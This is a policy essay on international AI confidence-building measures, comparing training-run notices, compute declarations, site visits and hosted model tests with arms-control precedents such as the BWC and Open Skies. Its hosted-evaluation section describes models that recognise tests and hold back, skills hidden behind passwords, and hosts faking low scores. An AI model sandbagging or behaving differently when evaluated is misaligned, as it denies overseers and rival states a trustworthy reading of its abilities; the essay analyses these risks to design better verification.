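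Engineers estimate the compute for a training run as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that the model trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the error.

A model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters that trains on 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens therefore needs 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and finish in 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days.

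Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. If this one used a tenth, it would need only 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a rule should be based on the calculations performed rather than the size of the finished model.

Governments already use compute thresholds at home. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required American companies to report planned training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. China requires companies to register AI services before offering them to the public, which happens after training. The United States and China would therefore both have to start collecting notices of training runs from companies before they could exchange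 them.

Researchers have given little attention to advance notice of training runs as a measure in its own right. Shoker and colleagues' 2023 list of confidence-building measures does not include it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further, proposing a treaty that would require states to approve and monitor training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and ban those above 10<sup>24</sup>. The example run is 180 times larger than the treaty's limit.

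The last column of the table sketches what a simple notice could look like.

| Part of the rule | Exercises, under the Vienna Document | Launches, under the 1988 agreement | Training runs, a possible draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Land forces exercising under one command, and landings by sea or air | Every long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | All compute used to produce a model, including earlier versions and later training |
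| Threshold | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | None | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with a yearly revision |
| How early | 42 days | 24 hours | 42 days before the start, and again before first use |
| Contents | Purpose, dates, area, units and numbers | Date, launch area and impact area | Developer, country where the chips are, start window, rough amount of compute, point of contact |
| Who may check | Up to three inspections a year | No inspectors, but satellites detect launches | Nobody at first |

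The Stockholm text is a useful model for computing rented abroad. The state hosting an exercise had to announce it even if none of its own troops took part, and so did any foreign state that sent enough troops. Under the same rule, if a Chinese company did a large training run in Thailand, both Thailand and China would have to announce it.

### Six weeks' warning

If the developer in the example gave 42 days' notice, a rival would have 94 days before the main training run ended. That is not enough time to build a large data centre, but the rival could start its own training run on chips it already had. It could also ask what the model was for, propose tests for both countries to run on it, or fix weak points in its own networks before a better hacking model appeared.

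The rival would get less warning as computing sites grew. A million chips would finish the same training run in about five days, so the rival would have 47 days' warning in total, nearly all of it from the notice period.

The delay could cost about $200 million if 100,000 chips stood idle for 42 days at $2 per chip per hour. Developers plan large training runs months ahead and can use the chips for other work in the meantime, so the real cost should be much lower. But training runs often fail and start again. The 1988 agreement allows for postponed launches with its four-day window, and a notice for training could similarly allow restarts within a month or so.

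The bigger limitation is that nobody knows before training what the model will be able to do. The draft therefore includes a second notice, sent after the developer has tested the model but before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses it for real work. A rival would probably learn more from the second notice than from the first.

### Splitting runs and training in stages

A developer could evade a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP much as Russia appears to have evaded the troop threshold. It could stop the example run halfway, at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, save the weights, and describe the rest as a new project. Counting all the compute that has gone into a set of weights, across projects, would close this loophole. But a developer could still train three separate models, one for hacking, one for biology and one for planning, at 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each. None would require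 notice, though an operator could use them together.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. After the main training run, developers have a model attempt many tasks and adjust it according to how well it does. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer stopped the main run at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then generated and trained on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, it would add 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The total would be 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but a rule that counted only the main run would miss this model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already counts later training.

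Even a full count of chip-hours can miss a large jump in ability. Training the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 more to turn V3 into R1, which was much better at mathematics and programming. If V3 had been subject to notice, a rival would have heard about it months before R1, but would not have heard about the extra 5% of compute that produced R1 unless the rule required a second notice.

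### Distillation and efficiency

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the answers of a larger one (the teacher). Training a student with 10<sup>11</sup> parameters on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens would take 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Generating those tokens with a teacher of 10<sup>12</sup> parameters would take another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The total is about a quarter of the threshold, yet the student might be able to do most of what the teacher can.

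Drafters could add the compute used to train the teacher model to the student's total, but then many small and harmless models would require notice. If the teacher belonged to another company, the student's developer might not know how much compute to add, and a developer that had copied the teacher without permission would be unlikely to disclose this in an official notice.

Better algorithms would make a compute threshold less effective even if every developer were honest. European states took 17 years to lower their threshold for announcing military exercises from 25,000 troops to 9,000, but a compute threshold would have to fall tenfold every year at the rate of progress IFP describes. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would not have covered it.

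States could instead announce the five largest training runs their companies plan each year. This rule would keep the focus on frontier models without constant revision, but it would miss a cheap model that could do what only the largest could do two years before. A falling threshold would cover that model but require many more notices. If states choose a falling threshold, they should make the reduction automatic unless both sides agree to stop it. Changing the Vienna Document required every state's consent, so one state has been able to block changes for ten years.

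### Training runs that nobody announces

A rival gets warning of an unannounced exercise only if it can see the exercise. Satellites can show 60,000 troops in a field, but they can't show a training run inside a data centre.

A rival could sometimes catch a false notice. If a developer announced the example run at a site with only 10,000 chips, the run would take 520 days instead of 52, and analysts could estimate from the site's power supply that it had too few chips to finish in 52. A missing notice would be much harder to detect. If a company released a powerful model that nobody had announced, its government would have to explain why there had been no notice. But a secret military model might never be released, so a notice rule would work best for commercial models, which worry rivals less.

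Advance notice of training runs would be of some use, because after a few years each government would know roughly how often the other's companies trained large models and how long the runs took. Officials who saw a new data centre could compare it with that record. But to find secret training runs, states would need a way to check how chips are used, or at least regular counts of each country's chips.

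### What a competitor would learn

A notice would also help rival companies. Suppose it gave only the total compute, 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a competitor guessed that the developer was using about 30 tokens per parameter. The compute would then be 6 × 30 × the square of the number of parameters, so the competitor could calculate that the model had 10<sup>12</sup> parameters. If the notice also gave the start date and the number of chips, the competitor could estimate when training would end and time its own release to come first.

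Governments could reduce this problem by exchanging notices confidentially and giving ranges instead of exact figures. A competitor who saw a notice of "between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP" could infer only that the model had between about 0.75 and 2.4 trillion parameters. The rival government would also learn less, because a training run in that range could take from 29 to 289 days on the same 100,000 chips.

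## Declarations, from biological laboratories to computing capacity

An advance notice covers one activity, while a declaration covers everything a state holds or does in a field, such as all its high-security laboratories or all its AI chips. States usually file declarations once a year, as they do for forces and weapons under the Vienna Document. The closest precedent for AI is the declaration system under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons. A laboratory that studies anthrax to make a vaccine can look much like one that studies it to make a weapon, and the treaty has no inspectors.

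### From the form to the comparison

In a declaration system, every state fills in the same form, so readers can compare a country's answers with those of other countries and with its own from the year before. A common deadline keeps governments from waiting to see what their rivals report. Someone then circulates the completed forms, other states ask about anything that looks odd, and analysts compare the answers with other evidence.

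The BWC system is much better at collecting returns than at examining them. Members report on the previous calendar year by 15 April. A four-person UN office in Geneva posts the returns on a website, which holds more than 2,300 going back to 1987. The office counts the returns but doesn't judge whether they are true. At an August 2025 meeting, Switzerland wanted the office to report on the returns' content as well, while Iran wanted any such summary to leave out open sources, according to the UN transcript, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Without outside sources, a summary could show only whether a state had contradicted itself.

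A government with doubts about another state can ask it directly or call a formal consultation under the treaty. Russia called one in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and the members reached no agreement.

### What the biological forms ask

In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) chose four topics for their declarations, and in 1991 they expanded the list to eight. Their only changes since then were minor ones in 2011, when they dropped form D.

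| Form | What a state reports | Added | How a secret weapons programme could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment | 1986 | Name the laboratory and misstate its purpose |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes | 1991 | Describe weapons work as defence |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1986 | Blame a natural source |
| C | Policy on publishing research | 1986 | Publish the harmless part |
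| D (dropped in 2011) | Contacts between scientists | 1986 | Keep weapons scientists at home |
| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 | Pass good laws and ignore them |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 | Deny that there were any |
| G | Plants that make vaccines for people | 1991 | Use a plant that officially makes something else |

Daniel Feakes, the head of the UN office, told the 2025 meeting that the returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". He meant "declaration" in the narrower sense common in arms control treaties, a binding statement that inspectors can check. Negotiations on a protocol that would have added such checks collapsed in 2001.

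### Why many states don't file

Participation is low but rising. Members filed 106 returns in 2023, the first year above 100, and a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), an independent report on BWC meetings. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had filed for that year, and the UN office expected another record (BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025)). The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Only 63 members, a third of the total, filed every year from 2020 to 2025.

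The declaration forms take work to prepare. At a workshop in late 2024, the UN office polled about 60 of the officials who prepare them. A third spent more than two weeks on the task, and 42% had been doing it for only a year or two. Many countries also give these officials no legal authority to demand information from other bodies. A ministry that had to ask AI companies for chip counts would have the same difficulty.

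It is also unclear what a state gains by filing, which CBW Events suggests may deter some governments. In the same poll, 29% of officials never looked at other countries' returns, 30% hardly ever did, and only 7% did so regularly. States that don't file face no penalty. In 2025, 65% of those that did file let only other governments see their returns, which shut out the academics and journalists most likely to study them. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists this restriction among the system's weaknesses, along with doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis.

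Secrecy probably explains few of the missing returns. Since 2022 the UN office has trained 1,888 people from 145 member states to fill in the forms, and filing has risen, which suggests that many governments mainly lacked staff and know-how. But the states that don't file have told the office little about why. Donors pay for most of the training, and Feakes warned that the gains could be lost if that funding stopped.

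When so many states file nothing, a rival can learn almost nothing from a missing return. A missing return was more informative among the nine states that agreed in the late 1990s to report their civilian plutonium every year. China filed a figure for the end of 2016 and then stopped, while it was building plants that could produce much more plutonium. Western analysts noticed the gap and worried about it because China had filed regularly before.

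In August 2026, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) provisionally agreed on new text about confidence-building measures, after the United States and Iran both asked for more time. The text will stand only if members also agree on the rest of a long report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists their last negotiating session for 7–11 December.

### The Soviet and Russian returns

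The system's worst known failure involved the Soviet Union, which joined the convention in 1975 while secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Russia told the 2025 meeting that it had taken part in the exchange every year since the exchange began in 1987, so the Soviet Union submitted its first five or so returns while the weapons programme was running.

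Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. The Soviet government denied his account when Britain and the United States raised it privately. In 1992 President Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop, and Russia admitted on the new form F that an offensive programme had existed from 1946 to March 1992. American and British officials thought the admission incomplete. Since 2021 the US government has judged that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

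The forms could have shown that certain laboratories existed, where they were and how secure they were, but not what the scientists intended. Until 1991 they didn't cover defence programmes or past weapons work, and the expanded forms still had gaps. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, for example, the Soviet Union had built a plant to produce anthrax in wartime and disguised it as a maker of pesticides and other farm products. Form G covers only vaccines for people, so a government could leave such a plant off it without writing anything false.

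Reports of outbreaks have a similar weakness. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed infected meat. Form B did not exist yet, but officials would presumably have given the same explanation on it. Scientists later used hospital lists, addresses and weather records to find that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

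Filing on time is therefore not evidence that a state has no secret programme, because a state with one has every reason to file on time too. A false return can still be useful later, since it records a government's claims, which others can check against a defector's testimony or a photograph. But if no such evidence emerges, it may reassure people who should be worried.

### What an AI declaration might contain

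A declaration for AI could cover four subjects.

| Subject | What a state might report | What outsiders could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The national total by type, with chips rented abroad listed separately | Chip sales, imports and electricity use |
| Large data centres | The location, power, owner and main use of each | Satellite images and building permits |
| Frontier projects | How many there are, who runs them and whether they are commercial, scientific or military | Released models, hiring and intelligence reports |
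| Responsible agencies | Which office supervises each project and answers questions about it | Whether that office replies |

Low participation would matter less for AI declarations than for biological ones. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, so honest declarations from those two governments would cover most of it.

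As of December 2026, no state appears to send other governments a regular declaration of its computing capacity. The main proposals come from researchers who want treaties that limit AI development. Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states report their chips and then let inspectors count them. Scher and colleagues would make reporting compulsory and combine it with intelligence, power monitoring and tips from whistleblowers. They would also ban any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored sites. Exchanging declarations without limits or inspectors would be a much smaller step than these proposals.

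Governments already publish or collect some of this information. Since 2024 the European Union has required most data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use each year, though it exempts those that serve only defence. China has published counts of its data centres. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the country had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large or very large data centres in 2023.

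China has also published something close to the first line of the table. Tao reports that figures released at a Chinese conference put national capacity at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, or 7.88 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. An H100, the chip analysts use as a common yardstick, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the same precision, so the Chinese total would equal about 790,000 H100s. A rival could compare that number with estimates of China's chip supply.

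### Checking a chip count against electricity

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 accelerators, another name for AI chips, and each uses 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. Together they would need:

1,000,000 × 1.4 kW = 1,400,000 kW = 1.4 GW

A rival can check a declaration of one million chips against the power capacity of the AI data centres it finds through satellite images and electricity records. If those sites can draw about 1.4 GW, the declaration is plausible. If they can draw 2.8 GW, the state may have left out a million chips, or the buildings may be half empty or hold many ordinary servers. If the rival finds only 0.7 GW, it may have missed some sites, some chips may still be in warehouses, or the state may have exaggerated to look stronger.

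The result depends heavily on the type of chip. If each chip used 2 kW, 1.4 GW would supply only 700,000 chips. A declaration that gives a total without naming the chip types is therefore much harder to check.

The method is also better at finding large errors than small ones. The 100,000 chips that finished a training run in 52 days in the earlier example would need only 140 MW, a tenth of the declared total. A state could leave them out, and a rival whose estimate was off by 10% would not notice. If states had to list only data centres above 50 MW, the same chips would fit into three unlisted sites of about 47 MW each. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because they expect developers to become better at training one model across several sites.

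### Horinger and Colossus 2

Outsiders can already learn a good deal without any declaration. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains the method used to estimate the Chinese site's capacity.

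The analysts began with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units indicate how much power a building can handle. Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that it is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, so the analysts left it out. Four finished buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

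Next they looked for signs of use. Coloured smears over some cooling fans showed that the blades were turning while the satellite took its picture, and one image showed what looked like water vapour above a tower. They concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips at the site from figures for Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. They estimated that it holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's current power for computing at 170 MW, or about 1.5 kW per chip, excluding cooling. The table's power figure for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

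| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 170 MW | About 946 MW |
| Compute, in H100s | 81,000 | About 1.1 million |
| H100s per megawatt | About 480 | About 1,200 |

Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only about 7% of its compute, because Huawei's chips deliver less compute per watt. A rival that measured only electricity would overestimate Horinger's compute by a factor of two and a half. Colossus 2 alone has more compute than China reported for the whole country in June 2025, although the two figures are 17 months apart.

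A declaration would replace several of the analysts' assumptions. Satellite images don't show which chips are in the racks or how many racks are full, so Epoch AI relied on a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the Horinger area. An honest list of chip types and numbers for each building would narrow the range considerably. If the same proportional uncertainty applied to the illustrative million chips, the true number could be from about 440,000 to 1.7 million. A national estimate should be less uncertain because errors at different sites partly cancel out, but a wrong assumption about chip type could affect every site at once.

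Declarations would also help account for chips that outsiders can't locate. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and the Horinger site had used about 11% of them by August. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Even if each used as many 910Cs as Horinger, about two-thirds of the chips sold would be elsewhere.

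Declaring new data centers in advance would add less, because satellites can watch their construction, and Epoch AI estimates that they take about two years to go from a shell to full operation. It is harder to discover what they are used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China is using its compute without more information, and suggests requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. A declaration could name the main users of each site and state how many frontier projects the country has. This information would be the most valuable in the declaration and the hardest to check, as the purpose of the work was in the Soviet returns.

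If analysts later found a large AI data centre missing from the declared list, they could ask why it had been left out without first proving what it was for.

### Rented and smuggled chips

A form that covers only a state's own territory would miss computing rented abroad, such as the Nvidia chips in Thailand that Moonshot AI used. BWC members disagree over a similar issue. Russia complains that the existing forms don't cover military biological work that states carry out in other countries, and wants a new form for it.

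The country hosting rented AI chips and the user's government could both declare them, as the Stockholm rules required for military exercises abroad. If a Chinese company rented chips in Thailand, each country's declaration could then serve as a check on the other's, as long as both marked the shared chips to avoid double counting. But China's government may not know what every company rents, and the Thai data centre's operator may know only the name of a middleman.

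Smuggled chips create a different problem, because declaring them means admitting that someone broke another country's export rules. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be more than enough for the 52-day training run.

Even if China reported only a total and not where its chips came from, American analysts could estimate how many had been smuggled. If it declared the equivalent of 2 million H100s, while its own production and legal imports came to 1.8 million, Washington would conclude that up to 200,000 had been smuggled and might tighten its export controls. Beijing would therefore have a reason to leave smuggled chips out of its declaration even if it used them only for commercial chatbots. If American analysts later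 found some of these chips, they could not easily tell whether China had hidden a military project or only avoided an embarrassing admission.

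## Visits, observation and hosted tests

A government that doubts a rival's declaration can ask to visit. If the host agrees, the visitors can confirm that a declared data centre exists and holds roughly what the host reported. They also learn how willing the hosts are to answer questions, and both sides find out whether a method of inspection works. But a visit to one site can't show that there are no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking declared computing and finding hidden data centres as separate tasks, and an invited visitor can help only with the first. Inspectors under the Vienna Document could choose where to go, whereas on a voluntary visit the host may choose the site, the date and the route.

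### The Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in March 1992, let its members fly unarmed planes over each other's territory and photograph it. The treaty was legally binding, unlike most confidence-building measures, but it did not limit their armed forces.

The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* describes how observation flights worked under the treaty. The visitors gave at least 72 hours' notice, and the host had 24 hours to say whether they could bring their own plane or had to use one of the host's. The visitors submitted a route at least a day before take-off. The host could ask for changes only for safety or logistical reasons, and could not close any area. The host received a copy of everything the sensors recorded, and other treaty members could buy the pictures.

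The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) allowed only four kinds of sensor and capped how much detail each could record. Cameras could distinguish objects 30 centimetres apart, enough to identify a tank or a fighter aircraft. Every sensor had to be commercially available to all members. The sensors could not record on the way to and from the agreed route because they had covers that crews could remove only from outside the plane. A member that wanted to use a new sensor had to demonstrate it to the others and get their unanimous approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020).

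These rules helped keep visitors from seeing too much, but also gave the host a chance to hide things. Congressional Research Service (2016) notes that 72 hours was long enough to suspend a sensitive exercise.

Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 flights from 2002 to 2019. Russia's foreign ministry counted 646 flights by Russia and 449 over it, according to VOV World's *Russia officially withdraws from Open Skies Treaty*. The flights were most useful to smaller European states, which had few or no satellites of their own.

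*The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* (Davis, 2021) describes how disputes over access built up over a decade. From 2010 Russia barred flights along its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. In 2014 it limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. The United States restricted Russian flights over Hawaii in 2017. In 2018 the dispute between Georgia and Russia prevented agreement on quotas, so no regular flights took place that year.

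The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies in November 2020, accusing Russia of violations. Russia then demanded that the remaining members promise in writing not to pass pictures of Russia to Washington, and to allow flights over American bases on their territory. Sixteen European states rejected this ultimatum, and Russia left in December 2021, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus. The other 32 members stayed in the treaty, but NATO countries don't fly over each other, so many of them had little left to observe.

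Russia's demand would probably come up again with AI. If British experts visited a Chinese data centre, Beijing would assume that Washington would read their report.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had not approved the treaty, but both superpowers said they were observing it. In the 1980s, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

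According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the accusations rested partly on a poor calibration. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, using a formula based largely on explosions in Nevada. Hot rock under Nevada weakens these waves, so the formula overestimated explosions in most other places. When analysts applied it to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons. They knew they had to correct for this, but their correction for Soviet tests was only about half what the data suggested.

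The United States wanted to measure nuclear tests on site using a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

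In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. CORRTEX, the cable-based method Washington trusted, put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons. The State Department insisted that the test had complied. The result was embarrassing but useful, because it showed that CORRTEX could also lead to a false accusation. A one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable can change its estimate by about 50 kilotons.

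On-site measurements also improved the estimates American analysts made from a distance. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) reports that these measurements helped lower American estimates of the yields of past and current Soviet tests. The committee could now rule out any major Soviet violation, but could not rule out a few slight ones.

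In June 1990 the two presidents signed new rules that allowed on-site measurement of tests above 50 kilotons and inspection of those above 35. To protect the host, the rules required visitors' equipment to include devices that kept it from collecting weapons secrets, and allowed American escorts to accompany Soviet staff at all times. The Senate consented that September, and the treaty took effect in December.

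The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine argue instead that the treaty had stalled mainly because the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing. CORRTEX can't detect secret tests because engineers have to install the cable beforehand, so the years spent on it brought a complete ban no closer. Some White House officials privately told *Scientific American* that this was part of the aim. The experiment did answer a real technical objection, but governments can also use joint experiments to put off a larger agreement.

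### American, British and Russian visits to biological sites

After Vladimir Pasechnik's defection revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, President Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit some of its institutes. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

The team visited four institutes in January 1991. Negotiations over the details had taken so long that the hosts had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that milling machines were for grinding salt. A second defector, who had helped receive the visitors, later confirmed that the Soviet side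 had deceived them.

The visitors could see through much of this because Pasechnik had told them what to look for. The visits also revealed more than the written declarations, because visitors could hear a junior scientist give one answer and his superior another.

Moscow insisted on return visits. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, three of which had contributed to the weapons programme that the United States ended in 1969. The team saw derelict equipment and claimed that the Americans were keeping a weapons capability in reserve.

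In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site. American and British teams visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994 and found large production plants in hardened buildings, with space for weapon-filling lines. But Russia defined each site by its legal boundary, so the visitors could not enter suspicious buildings next door unless they gave up a visit elsewhere.

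In early 1994 Russian teams visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain. Two of the sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the anger of Pfizer and other American drug companies contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject inspections under the biological weapons treaty.

The visits ended because Russia would not open its military sites or give a full account of its past programme, and Western leaders turned to matters that seemed easier to settle. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart about the process and got no reply. The visits had confirmed much of what Pasechnik said, but the two Western governments still did not know whether Russia had ended the programme.

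### A guided visit to a data centre

Suppose China invited American experts to Huawei's data centre at Horinger, where Epoch AI had to estimate the number of chips from outside.

China would first give the visitors a list of the chips in each building. The visitors would walk through the halls, count the racks, open some of them and compare the chips' serial numbers with the list. They would also read the power meters and question the engineers. China could cover screens and network diagrams, hide customers' names and let the visitors use only a camera that both sides had examined, as under the Open Skies Treaty.

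One honest visit could also improve estimates for other sites. If visitors learned how many chips a building with a given amount of cooling held, analysts could apply that figure to similar buildings, much as measurements at a few Soviet nuclear tests improved estimates of the others.

The host could fill some racks with empty cases. If 100 of 1,000 racks were fake and the visitors opened 30 at random, the chance of missing every fake would be about 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or 4%. If only ten were fake, the chance would be about 74%. A random check is therefore good at exposing large frauds. The host could also borrow chips from another site, so visiting both on the same day would help.

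It is much harder to learn what the chips do. An army needs days to hide an exercise, but a data centre operator can stop training a military model and start training a commercial one within minutes. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep records of the computations they run, which inspectors could check by rerunning samples on computers both sides trust. Such computers don't exist yet. These checks would also go beyond confidence-building and make the visit a form of verification.

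### A hosted evaluation

In a hosted evaluation, foreign experts choose tests and the host runs them on its own model. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: confirming that the host is testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and finding tests that measure something useful.

Suppose Chinese experts want to know whether an American company's model can break into a power grid's control system. The evaluation might go as follows.

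1. The two sides agree on the subject, but the experts keep the individual tests sealed.
2. The company calculates a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
3. On the day, the experts draw some of the tests at random and watch the company run them.
4. The experts receive the scores, and the full answers where these would not teach anyone to carry out an attack.
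5. If the company later releases the model, an agreed third party checks that the fingerprint matches.

In a hosted test, the model's weights never leave the company's computers. Visiting Chinese experts have secrets to protect as well, because a test built around a particular software flaw would reveal that China knows about the flaw. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that tests for dangerous abilities could expose national security information. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

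A host can fake a low score more easily than a high one. If a model breaks into a test network, observers know it has the skill, but if it fails, they can't tell whether it lacks the skill or is holding back. This seriously weakens hosted tests as a source of reassurance, because the host usually wants to show that its model can't do something dangerous.

| How a low score could mislead | What would reduce the risk |
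|---|---|
| The host presents a weaker model | Match its fingerprint with the model that customers use |
| The host trains the model to fail tests it has seen before | Mix old tests with new ones and look for a gap in the scores |
| The host gives the model poor tools or too little time | Let the visitors set the tools, time and instructions |
| The model recognises the test and holds back | Make tests resemble ordinary work, then train the model briefly on the task and test it again |

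Even when the host is honest, the written reasoning of recent models sometimes includes remarks that a task looks like a test, and the models may then behave differently without their developer intending it. Researchers have trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, and found that a little further training on good examples usually brings the skill back. A visitor could ask for this further training, but the host would have to carry it out.

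The fingerprint can show that the tested model is the one on sale, but it cannot rule out that the host has a stronger model elsewhere.

### A demonstration of a safeguard

A host could instead show how its safeguards work. One safeguard that Scher and Thiergart favour puts chips in small groups, perhaps of 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. The host can still use the chips to answer customers' questions, but it can't easily combine the groups for a large training run.

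As an illustration, chips training a model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters might have to exchange 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes after every step. Over a connection that carries 1.25 × 10<sup>8</sup> bytes a second, each exchange would take about four and a half hours. A run of 50,000 steps would take 25 years, though the same connection could carry about 25 million words of text a second. But if a developer found a way to exchange a hundredth as much data, the run would take only three months, so the two governments would have to lower the limit as methods improved.

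In a demonstration, the visitors would choose two groups of chips, watch the host try to train a model across them and measure how slowly the training ran. The host could keep the model and customers' data private, but it would have to reveal how the connection between the groups worked. It might have hidden a second cable, or might remove the limit on the connection once the visitors had left. Visitors could reduce these risks by choosing the groups at random, taking an identical device home to examine, and returning at short notice.

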